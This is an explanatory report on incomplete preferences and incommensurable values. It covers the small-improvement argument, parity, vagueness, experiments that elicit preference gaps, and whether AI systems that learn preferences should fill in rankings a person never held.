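# Whether incomplete preferences and incommensurable values should be completed

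## What incomplete preferences are, and why an AI might complete them

In decision theory, a person has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, they neither prefer one option to the other nor find the two equally good. Someone may clearly prefer more pay to less for the same hours, yet have no ranking between a well-paid job with long hours and a modestly paid one with free evenings. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that no such pair exists. Its founders doubted this assumption in the 1940s, and economists and philosophers have argued about it since. The question now matters in practice because developers build AI systems that learn what a person wants and then act for that person. Such a system will eventually face a pair of options that the person never ranked, and the easiest course is to supply the missing ranking.

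### Preference, indifference and completeness

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, all things considered. To be indifferent between two options is to find them exactly equally good, not merely to lack a preference between them. If one of them then gets even a dollar better, an indifferent person will prefer it. The small-improvement argument, the usual test for gaps in preferences, relies on this. Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

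Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, a person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. A pair with neither preference nor indifference is a gap, whatever caused it. Economists usually define preference and indifference using a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. A person prefers p to q when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, and is indifferent when both hold. Completeness requires at least one of them to hold for every pair, so a gap is a pair for which neither holds. The axiom is so routine in economics that "rationality" often just means completeness plus transitivity, as Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*.

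Expected utility theory holds that a rational person ranks risky options by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. This gives every option one number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the theory requires complete preferences, and no single utility function can represent a person whose preferences are incomplete.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, were uneasy about the completeness axiom. They wrote that it is "very dubious" whether treating it as valid is "appropriate or even convenient" (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). They conceded that a theory without the axiom was possible, with a many-dimensional utility instead of a single number, but they found it less satisfactory and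 did not develop it.

Aumann (1962) made the first systematic attempt to do without completeness, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Aumann thought all the axioms described real people inaccurately, but singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for how people ought to choose. In one of Aumann's examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, but reverses that preference when the odds are 25 to 75. There ought to be a break-even point somewhere in between, but the person may be unwilling to name one. It is hard to see what mistake this person has made, whereas someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences that conflict with one another. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002) likewise says it is not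 evident that completeness is a basic requirement of rationality in the way that transitivity is.

### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Many gaps arise where values conflict, and two words that sound alike tend to blur the discussion. Values are incommensurable when they have no common scale or fixed rate of exchange. Options are incomparable when no positive comparison holds between them. ("Better than" is a positive comparison because it states how two things stand to each other; "not better than" only rules something out.)

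The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces the idea of incommensurability to the Pythagoreans, who found that the side and the diagonal of a square could not both be whole multiples of any one unit. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is plainly longer. Chang makes the same point about values. Justice and mercy plausibly share no unit of measurement, yet a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a parking officer's merciful decision not to write a ticket. So options can be comparable even when the values they serve are incommensurable. But if two options are incomparable, no common unit measures them, because otherwise we could rank them by that unit.

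A comparison also has to be made in some respect. Two careers may be easy to rank for financial security but impossible to rank for the sense of purpose they would give, so a claim that two options are incomparable means little unless it specifies the respect.

Chang further argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only positive comparisons. On this view, two options can also be on a par, which means they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers use the terms in this area differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to options when neither is better and they are not equally good, and the philosopher Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. This report uses "incommensurable" only for values and "incomparable" only for options.

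A gap in someone's preferences is a fact about that person, whereas incomparability is a fact about the options, so either can occur without the other. Someone can have a gap between two comparable jobs because they haven't read the contracts. They can also prefer one of two incomparable options as a matter of taste.

### Two jobs

A small numerical example makes the arguments about gaps easier to follow. A person scores jobs on income and family time, in that order. Job A scores (8, 3) and job B scores (4, 7). A+ is job A with slightly better pay, (8.2, 3), and A− is job A with slightly worse pay, (7.8, 3). A job's total is its income score times a weight between 0 and 1, plus its family-time score times one minus that weight. The person has no single weight in mind and considers any income weight from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable, but none outside that range.

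| Job | Scores (income, family time) | Total at income weight 0.4 | Total at income weight 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (8, 3) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| B | (4, 7) | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| A+ | (8.2, 3) | 5.08 | 6.12 |
| A− | (7.8, 3) | 4.92 | 5.88 |

At 0.6 job A comes out ahead of B, and at 0.4 it comes out behind. Since the person accepts both weights, there is no preference between the two jobs. There is no indifference either. If A and B were exactly equal, the raise in A+ would put it ahead of B at every acceptable weight, and at 0.4 it still trails, 5.08 to 5.8. The pay cut in A− does not settle the matter for B, because at 0.6 A− still leads by 5.88 to 5.2. Between A+ and A, on the other hand, the person has a firm preference, since A+ has the higher total at every weight in the range. (Totals move in a straight line as the weight changes, so checking the two ends is enough.)

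Income and family time are incommensurable for this person in the sense just given. One point of family time is worth 1.5 points of income at an income weight of 0.4 but only two thirds of a point at 0.6, so there is no fixed rate of exchange. The person can still rank many jobs that offer more of one and less of the other. For example, a job at (5, 3) pays better than B, but the person prefers B because it scores higher at both ends of the range, with 5.8 against 3.8 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.2 against 4.2 at 0.6.

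A completion is a complete, transitive ranking that keeps every preference and every indifference the person already had. The obvious way to get one here is to pick a weight. B beats A by 5.65 to 5.25 at a weight of 0.45, while A beats B by 5.75 to 5.35 at 0.55. At 0.5, A and B tie at 5.5, and A+ beats B with 5.6. All three rankings keep the person's existing preferences and differ only over what the person had left open, so we can't tell from those preferences which ranking is right.

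Real cases are less precise than this example. Few people could give the limits of their own range to one decimal place, and many would be reluctant to score family time at all.

### Why a system that acts for someone tends to complete

Most methods for teaching an AI system what people want assume that there is one function to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes among these methods inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Both assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and that a system which optimizes the function will behave as people want. Such a function assigns one number to each outcome, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. Using one therefore treats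 the person's preferences as complete, often without anyone having decided that they are.

The assistance game shows the same pattern in a formal model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows, so the robot must learn it from the human's behaviour. The robot starts out uncertain about which complete ranking the human has, but it is designed on the assumption that the human has one. If it is unsure whether the right weight on income is 0.4 or 0.6, it still assumes that there is a right weight. The person in the jobs example may have no such weight for the robot to learn.

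The training data do little to correct this premise. Benavoli and colleagues note that a human annotator usually sees two answers and has to pick one, with no way to report that she finds them incomparable. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, mention mathematical and computational simplicity as another reason to keep assuming completeness. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the problem is more fundamental, because current AI agents are designed as optimisers. On Wang's account, even agents that optimise several objectives at once cannot identify when those objectives leave the options unranked.

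An AI might also complete preferences because it has to act. An assistant asked to accept one of two job offers by Friday can't give the employer "no ranking" as an answer. This is a weaker reason for completion than it looks, because the assistant can pick A without ranking it above B, just as people take one of two jobs without deciding that it is better. A ranking has consequences beyond the pick. Suppose the assistant settles on a weight of 0.55 for income in order to choose A. It will then also rank a job at (7.3, 3) above B, by 5.365 to 5.35. It will therefore advise the person to take a job like A with 0.7 points less income rather than take B, even though that advice doesn't follow from any view the person held.

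### Repair or distortion

The most respectable motive for completing preferences is idealization, which means replacing a person's present preferences with those the person would have after correction or reflection. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word differently, for a modelling simplification.) Idealization is appealing because people choose in haste, on bad information and under the influence of how a question is worded. Cailloux and Destercke describe a recruiter who collects data on past hiring and discovers a bias against applicants from some social group. The recruiter wants a model that departs from those past choices instead of reproducing them.

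The recruiter, though, is getting rid of a preference that careful thought rejects. Filling a gap is different, because there is no preference to reject. Treating it as the same kind of correction assumes that the gap is itself a defect that better information or longer thought would remove. Sometimes that is true. Suppose the person in the jobs example learns that job B comes with a long commute and really deserves 4 for family time. B is now (4, 4), which totals 4.0 at any weight, and A scores higher throughout the range. The new information has closed the gap without changing the person's values. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a harder case, in which a person cannot choose between two insurance policies. Information may help if the person is unsure how likely illness is, but the same information will not help if the person is unsure how much risk to tolerate.

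The question is whether completion repairs a defect in a person's preferences or adds something the person never held. Those who suspect a defect can appeal to a view that Chang reports is common among philosophers, that a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as the other. If that is right, people facing incomparable options have no justified choice, and an adviser who could find a ranking would help them. But Nielsen and Rigotti warn that an analyst who gives people no chance to reveal gaps in their preferences may draw inferences on their behalf that leave them worse off. This danger is hard to notice because a completion, by definition, contradicts nothing the person has settled. It can distort their preferences only by adding to them, as when an assistant that has fixed the weight at 0.5 reports that the person prefers A+ to B.

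## Telling a gap from indifference, ignorance and vagueness

When someone compares jobs A and B and says "I have no preference", they may find the jobs exactly equally good, they may not know enough to rank them, or there may be no ranking to know. A system that acts for this person needs to work out which is true, because supplying a ranking would mean something different in each case.

### The small-improvement argument

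The usual test for indifference is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, credits Leonard Savage with using the idea as a behavioural test in 1954 and Ronald de Sousa with turning it into an argument for incomparability in 1974. For the two jobs, where A+ is job A with slightly better pay, the argument goes like this:

1. The person prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
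2. The person prefers A+ to A.
3. The person does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Anyone who prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B also prefers A+ to B.
5. So the person is not indifferent between A and B, and the pair is a gap.

Lines 1 to 3 report one person's attitudes. Line 4 is a general principle that relies on transitivity. Suppose the person prefers A+ to A (A+ ≻ A) and is indifferent between A and B. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ held too, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B. Chang gets the same result from the principle that equally good options can always replace each other in comparisons. But Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that this principle entails line 4, so Chang's rewording doesn't avoid transitivity.

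The person in the jobs example, who accepts any income weight from 0.4 to 0.6, fits lines 1 to 3, but the size of the improvement matters. If family time stays at 3, a job beats B at every acceptable weight only if it scores above 10 on income, and loses at every one only if it scores below about 6.7. Raising the income score from 8 to 10.5 would therefore make the person prefer the improved job to B, without showing that they had been indifferent before. The improvement should be just large enough for the person to be sure that A+ beats A, so a raise too small to notice would not work either. In Chang's version of the test, which compares apple pie with lemon sorbet, the improvement is a dollop of whipped cream on the pie. If one dollop makes too little difference, Chang suggests two and some extra cinnamon.

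### Two objections to the argument

Raleigh's main complaint is that the argument can also be reversed. If we keep lines 1 to 3 but assume completeness instead of line 4, the person must be indifferent between A and B, since they prefer neither job. They also prefer A+ to A but do not prefer A+ to B, so line 4 is false and transitivity fails. The three reports do not support either conclusion over the other, so the argument can't persuade anyone who has not already weighed completeness against transitivity.

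Weighing transitivity against completeness is difficult. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to transitivity, such as long chains of tiny changes, or cases in which different features of the options matter in different pairings. The standard defence of transitivity is that intransitive preferences allow a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the person worse off. Raleigh notes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they seem to give no reason to prefer transitivity when one of the two must be given up. Raleigh still has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice.

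Raleigh is right about the logic, but the objection does little to help anyone trying to complete the person's preferences. A utility function needs both completeness and transitivity. A system that keeps completeness by recording B as tied with both A and A+ still can't assign numbers to the three jobs, because A and A+ would both need the same number as B, but A+ would also need a higher number than A. And a "tie" that remains after a raise no longer means that the person finds the jobs exactly equally good. The only way to keep both axioms is to reject one of the three reports.

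Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument does not separate incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". In the jobs example, suppose "better job" is vague, and every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable way of making it precise. A and B tie only at 0.5, so "neither A nor B is better" is true only at that weight. But A+ beats B at 0.5, so there is no weight at which "neither A nor B is better" and "A+ is not better than B" are both true. Someone who asserts both may have mistaken "not clearly better" for "not better".

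So the small-improvement argument can rule out indifference, for anyone who accepts transitivity, but it doesn't reveal what has taken indifference's place.

### Ignorance

Perhaps one job is better and the person can't tell which. The small-improvement argument works best on options that differ a great deal, which are also the options people find hardest to compare. Raleigh cites Donald Regan, who argued that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all three reports and should say only that they are uncertain. If the person is only uncertain, completing the ranking means discovering a fact, as when they learn about job B's long commute. The completed ranking is then either right or wrong, so a system that guesses may get it wrong.

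In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) answers with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. You have all the relevant information, and you are the authority on how things taste to you. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee might fade by the time you drink the tea. Chang replied that the example could instead be about which of two dresses you like more, with both in view at once.

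People can be wrong about which career would be better for them. To argue that ignorance isn't always the explanation, Chang describes a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued over it at length, and concluded that neither shows more talent. The members don't feel uncertain, and they think they have positive evidence that neither is better. The committee could still be wrong, but the example shifts some of the burden of proof to those who diagnose ignorance, who have to explain why careful people make the same mistake so often.

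Ignorance should also affect how someone chooses. Suppose they think there is one right weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and consider every value in that range equally likely. Each job's average total is then its total at 0.5, where A and B tie, so a small raise should lead them to choose A+ over B. If it doesn't, they aren't treating the weight as an unknown quantity, or at least not in the way expected utility theory recommends.

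### Vagueness

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), argues that these cases are only vagueness. A vague word has many sharpenings, which are acceptable ways of making it precise, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. In the jobs example, the sharpenings are the weights. Neither "A is better than B" nor "B is better than A" is definitely true, but on every weight one of them is better or they tie. Broome contrasts this with "hard" incommensurateness, where it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they are not equal.

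Broome once thought that a purely formal principle excluded the hard kind. According to the principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Broome now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers holidays in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might count as better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large.

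The case for vagueness now rests on two other considerations. One is that gaps seem to come in degrees. A job at (9.5, 3) leaves a gap with B, but it is ahead of B at every weight above about 0.42, while A is ahead of B only above 0.5. It therefore makes sense to say that the better-paid job is closer than A to beating B. Vagueness explains this more easily than hard incommensurateness, which needs further assumptions.

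The other consideration involves a sequence of choices. Suppose the person turns down A+ for B on Monday, then gives up B for A on Tuesday. They end up with A when they could have had A+. Turning down A+ was acceptable only at weights up to about 0.49, and taking A over B only at weights of 0.5 or more. So on every sharpening at least one of the choices was a mistake, even if nobody can say which. Broome thinks this verdict is right and doesn't follow from the rival accounts.

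Chang's main objection to treating hard cases as vagueness is that stipulation can settle a borderline case but not a hard one. If Jack and Jill have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", they may know everything about Herbert's hair and still find him a borderline case. If Jack flips a coin and puts him in one pile while Jill puts him in the other, they don't really disagree. But if they are asked whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin flip leaves the question open, and if they answer differently they have something to argue about. Chang allows that evaluative words might have a special kind of vagueness that stays open to argument, but says that anyone who believes in it has to explain what it is.

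In a reply chapter in the same volume, Chang also rejects Broome's verdict on the Monday and Tuesday choices. Chang thinks part of the point of hard choices is that we are free to change direction, even at some loss. The two sides therefore have no agreed starting point, because Chang rejects vagueness for the same result that Broome counts as its advantage.

If Broome is right, completion means choosing one acceptable sharpening. A system that settles on a weight of 0.55 has adopted a narrower meaning of "better job" rather than learned that A is better, and the person could just as properly adopt 0.45.

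### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, go further and argue that no two things are incomparable in the sense at issue. They claim that, for every comparative expression in ordinary language, if it makes sense to assess two things for the relevant quality, then one has at least as much of it as the other. Their evidence includes inferences that seem valid whatever the quality, such as the inference that if Sue's invention is useful and Lou's isn't, then Sue's is more useful.

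The small-improvement argument claims that neither of two jobs, A and B, is better than the other, and that A+, a slightly improved version of A, is not better than B either. One objection assumes that something good is always better than something that is not good. If the standard for a good job falls between A and A+, then B either meets it and is better than A, or misses it and is worse than A+. Either way, one of the argument's claims is false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to arguments from this principle. Anyone who already believes in incomparability has a motive to doubt the principle for qualities with several dimensions, since a job might narrowly miss the standard because of its pay without being worse overall than a job that narrowly meets it.

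In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) extend the claim from value to preference. They argue that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee. "Like more" is a comparative, so it obeys the rule. They conclude that everyone has complete preferences, including irrational people. They add that speakers of Irish, Mandarin, Hindi and Finnish naturally state preferences with an explicit comparative. On their view, an apparent gap is a preference the person doesn't know they have. This would also weaken Chang's coffee case, because it denies that people can always tell what they prefer.

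The weak point is the step from "prefers" to "likes more". Someone who thinks that preferring an option means judging it better, or being disposed to choose it, need not accept that step. Dorr and colleagues argue against both views, but they also suspect that almost everyone else would reject their conclusion. Even if they are right, completing a person's preferences would mean discovering a fact about that person, and a system can only guess at the fact if neither the person's choices nor their reflection reveals it. The person could not correct the guess by saying "I have no preference", because on this view they might be mistaken about that.

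### Incomparability and parity

Joseph Raz accepted the reports as they stand. He held that two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and something could be better than one of them without being better than the other. This account doesn't rely on an unknown fact or a vague word. Raz also gave a reason to expect such cases. Andersson and Herlitz describe his example of spending time with one's spouse, which people refuse to exchange for money. Raz thought that refusal was part of what makes the relationship what it is.

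Completion would then mean inventing a ranking. For A and B this might be harmless, if the person treats the ranking as a way to reach a decision. For the marriage it would do harm, because putting a price on the time would damage what the person valued. Boot (2008) explains in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that Raz did not think such choices are irrational. In Raz's view, reason identifies the eligible options and the will picks one.

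The difficulty for Raz is that very different things seem comparable when one of them is bad enough. Chang builds the "chaining argument" for parity on this:

1. Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small-improvement test for creativity, so neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.
2. Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him.
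3. A series of tiny improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
4. A tiny change in a single respect cannot make two comparable but very different things incomparable.
5. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable after all, which puts them on a par.

The argument depends mainly on step 4, which Chang admits has exceptions. Suppose we can't trade one person's well-being against another's, and we call one outcome better only if someone gains and nobody loses. The outcomes (10, 9) and (9, 10) are then incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first. Chang therefore restricts step 4 to comparisons that balance one respect against another.

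Boot argues that the step fails even there. Suppose career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for working environment, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse in both respects, so we can rank them without weighing salary against environment. If C's salary score rises above 5, each career is better in one respect, which creates a trade-off. Chang could start the chain later, from a career that pays a few cents more than B and has a much worse environment. Boot replies that we can rank that pair by ignoring the few cents, which doesn't show whether larger differences can be traded.

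The argument also looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chang grants this but replies that these cases don't behave like borderline cases, for the reason Jack and Jill illustrate.

In the jobs example, the person already trades pay against family time when they rank a job at (5, 3) below B, so Boot's missing trade-off isn't what breaks the chain. When pay is 6.6, the job loses to B at every acceptable weight. When pay rises to 6.8, there is at least one acceptable weight at which it doesn't lose, and the preference for B disappears. From the same numbers, a believer in parity will say that the job has gone from worse than B to on a par with B, and a follower of Raz will say that it has gone from worse to incomparable.

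If A and B are on a par, it is false to rank one above the other or to call them equal. Chang thinks a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it, so completing the ranking truthfully would take a commitment rather than a calculation. Boot doubts that calling the options comparable helps anyone choose, since the reasons for the chosen option still don't outweigh the reasons for the other.

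### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz, and later Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, define how two options compare in value by what people ought to prefer. As Dorr and colleagues summarise the account, A is better than B if one ought to prefer A, and the two are equally good if one ought to be indifferent. If one may prefer either, they are on a par. It may also be permissible to have a gap. Andersson and Herlitz count fifteen possible relations when all the combinations of permissible attitudes are included.

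This view is attractive because two well-informed people can rank A and B in opposite ways without either being wrong, and we don't have to assume a hidden fact about which is better. In the jobs example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would give one permissible ranking, and completion would mean adopting one of these rankings. That is not a mistake, but the person could have adopted another, or perhaps none, so a system that adopts one for them makes a choice they were free to make themselves.

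Dorr and colleagues find a logical problem at the edges of the range of weights. A job at (10, 3) ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and beats it at every higher weight, so everyone must either prefer the job or be indifferent. The job is therefore at least as good as B, but B is not at least as good as the job, which is what "better" ordinarily means. On this account, though, the job isn't better, because someone with a weight of 0.4 may be indifferent. Dorr and colleagues do not accept this result, but they say Rabinowicz seems willing to.

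### Questions that help, and where they stop

An interviewer, or an AI system that can ask questions, can still narrow things down.

| Question | Answer | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would slightly better pay make you choose A, and slightly worse pay make you choose B? | Yes to both | Indifference |
| Is there anything you could find out that would settle it? | "Yes, how long the commute is" | Ignorance |
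| If we agreed on a more exact meaning of "better job", would that settle which is better? | Yes | Vagueness |
| Could someone with the same facts rank them the other way without making a mistake? | Yes | Several permissible rankings, or vagueness |
| Does it seem wrong even to consider trading one for the other? | Yes | Incomparability of the kind Raz described |

The question about pay is the most reliable, as long as the changes are the right size. It can still mislead, because a small raise will also settle the choice for someone who averages over an unknown weight. The question about missing facts reveals only ignorance that people can describe. Someone who can't name a fact they would want to know might still be ignorant, and if Dorr and colleagues are right, such a person always is.

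Asking the question about meaning invites the person to take sides between Broome and Chang, which most people have no reason to do. A "no" could mean that the options are on a par, or that the person dislikes settling an important matter by definition. It helps to add that the question is about which job is better, not which to take, since people happily flip coins to decide which to take.

No question in the table separates parity from incomparability. Asking whether a much worse version of A would lose to B doesn't help, because both Chang and Raz's defenders can say yes. A record of choices doesn't help either. If the acceptable weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, each weight could be a sharpening of a vague word or a permissible ranking, or the range could mark where two jobs are on a par or incomparable. In each case the person may take A one day and B the next, and may turn down A+ for B.

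## Asking people about gaps: what the experiments find

Someone who takes job A over job B may prefer A, be indifferent between them, or have a gap in their preferences. Economists usually assume that people prefer what they pick, so the preferences they infer are complete even if the person's own preferences have gaps.

A longer record of choices helps a little. The person in the jobs example might take A+ over A, then A over B, and on another day B over A+. No complete and transitive ranking produces that cycle. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1957 remark by Luce and Raiffa that cycles often occur when people force themselves to choose between incomparable options. But a slip or a change of mind can produce the same cycle, and if the person happens to take B every time, the record shows no sign of the gap. Long records are also difficult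 to check. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) finds that testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard when the preference is allowed to be incomplete.

Researchers who want to find gaps let people report them, but this makes it harder to decide what to pay them. Economists prefer answers that have consequences, so they usually draw one question at random at the end of an experiment and pay each subject according to the answer. If the answer is "I don't know", the experimenter still needs a rule for what the subject gets, and that rule affects how many people say they don't know. Nielsen and Rigotti describe two earlier solutions. In the 1980s, Cohen and colleagues let the experimenter choose for anyone who didn't know, and about 10 percent of subjects showed indecision. Cubitt and colleagues (2015) let people say they were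 unsure but also made them give a best estimate, which determined their pay. In that study, 87 percent said they were unsure at least once.

### Skipping the question

Nielsen and Rigotti's own solution was to base subjects' pay on a question they had never seen. Their online subjects compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. For each pair, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or tick "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm estimated each subject's preferences from these answers and used the estimate to pick a gamble for them from a new pair. It ignored every question the subject had marked "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to choose that option whenever ranking the gambles might make the estimate less accurate.

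More than 1,300 people took part across all versions of the experiment. Of the 639 people in the main sample, 39 percent reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3 percent of all comparisons. People who reported any gaps did so in about 7 percent of their comparisons. Subjects seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti paired a gamble with itself, 93 percent of subjects ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. Subjects also tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones.

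Ignorance of the odds explains few of these gaps. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent reported a gap, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When the researchers replaced the dictionary with a draw from cards with known odds, 37 percent still reported one. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from people's unsettled attitudes to risk, and better information about the odds would not close them.

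In another version, with 200 new subjects, the share who reported a gap rose to 76 percent. Nielsen and Rigotti take this to suggest that gaps are more common when options are complex, and that 39 percent is a lower bound. But this version also hid information, because some gambles had symbols in place of dollar amounts and others gave the payoff as a long sum containing those symbols. When both gambles paid $14 in one case and two different unknown amounts in the other, 36 percent of subjects said they didn't know how they ranked the two, and about half said so for the long sums. Many of these people lacked the figures, so the result is better evidence that people will use an "I don't know" option when they have reason to than that complexity creates gaps in their values.

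The payment scheme is the weak point of the design. The researchers told subjects little about the algorithm, and they accept that the scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers in theory. The 27 percent of subjects who clicked for more detail were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a gap, so some of the others may have avoided the option because they didn't understand it. One version of the algorithm also fitted a single utility function to each subject's answers. Skipped questions didn't influence the estimate, but the function still ranked every pair of gambles, including the skipped ones. An assistant that lets its user skip questions and then fits one function to the remaining answers fills in the user's gaps in the same way.

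### Paying to put off the choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied what people would give up to avoid choosing. Their subjects saw every menu of two to five headsets, which were similar in price but had different features. One group had to choose from each menu, while the other could instead tick "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each person, asked for a final choice from it, and gave one person in four the headset they chose. A winner who had put off the choice lost 50 pence or £1 from a cash allowance, depending on the experiment, while a winner who switched from an earlier choice lost £4 or £6. Putting off the choice therefore cost less than choosing and then switching, as it does in a shop with a strict returns policy.

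Of the 154 people who could wait, 35 percent did so at least once, and those who did put off nearly half of their choices on average. The researchers compared two models of each person's record. In the first, the person maximizes a utility function. In the second, the person has incomplete preferences and chooses only when one option on the menu beats all the rest. The second model fitted better for 81 percent of the people who had waited, although it fitted only 30 percent of them perfectly.

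People might wait for other reasons. In the first of the two experiments, they could try the headsets before the final choice, so waiting let them learn more. In the second experiment they could not, and the amount of waiting did not change significantly. People also did not wait more on later or longer menus, as they would if they were tired or overwhelmed. In the first experiment, however, 58 people put off choosing from a menu with only one headset on it. The researchers excluded them and kept 86 others, but evidently many people will put off a choice even when there is nothing to compare. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that waiting may reflect unstable preferences or a wish to keep one's options open.

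In an older experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, subjects could either keep both a gamble and a sum of cash open for a week or commit at once to a slightly better version of one of them. If someone kept both open, Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted the pair as a gap. Some subjects did give up the improvement to wait, but the design is especially open to the objection about flexibility.

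If people can name only one option, someone who finds two options equally good will seem to prefer the one they name. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) therefore let subjects choose several options from a menu, and let half of them put off the choice at a small expected cost. The 282 subjects each made 50 choices among pairs of gift cards. When two options are both on the menu, someone who finds them equally good should take both or neither. Someone who has a gap between them, and who chooses only what is at least as good as everything else on the menu, should take neither. Utility maximization best explained the choices of 33 percent of subjects, and incomplete preferences best explained those of 22 percent. No model explained the choices of the remaining 45 percent well.

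A similar experiment gave a different result. Bouacida, in *Identifying choice correspondences* (2021), had people choose between four paid tasks and tried to work out all the tasks each person would have been happy to choose. The method identified all of these tasks for 18 percent of subjects and narrowed them down for another 40 percent. Complete and transitive preferences explained 40 percent of the observed choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more. A model with complete preferences, in which choices also depend on what else is on the menu, explained 96 percent. That model permits more behaviour, so its better fit isn't strong evidence for it. It is more informative that allowing for incomplete preferences explained nothing extra, which suggests that gaps are not the usual reason people's choices don't fit a single ranking, and that an analyst who infers gaps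 from inconsistent choices will often be wrong.

### Leaving it to chance

Another way to avoid choosing is to leave the choice to a random device. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave people 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the colour they had picked in advance. Urn B always held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Urn A held a known mixture that changed by five balls each time, from all red to all black. Subjects could choose A, choose B, or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns". If they ticked indifference, a fair random device determined the urn.

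This amounts to a small-improvement test with 21 steps. Someone who is exactly indifferent when urn A holds 50 winning balls should prefer A when it holds 55 and B when A holds 45, so indifference can occur at one step at most. About half the subjects ticked the indifference option more than once. When the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure sum of money, hardly anyone ticked it more than once, so carelessness or a loose understanding of "indifferent" is unlikely to explain the result.

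But some people may like the random device for its own sake, or use it to hedge against a bad mixture in urn B. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl 2019), therefore makes the narrower claim that the choices conflict with complete preferences only if we also assume that blending both options with the same known gamble never changes which one a person prefers. A further experiment charged a small fee for the random device. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the people who used the device repeatedly were never willing to pay for it, and about a third always were. Those who always paid presumably wanted the randomness, while those who never paid look more like people with a gap. If about half of all subjects used the device repeatedly in this experiment too, roughly a quarter of subjects would have gaps.

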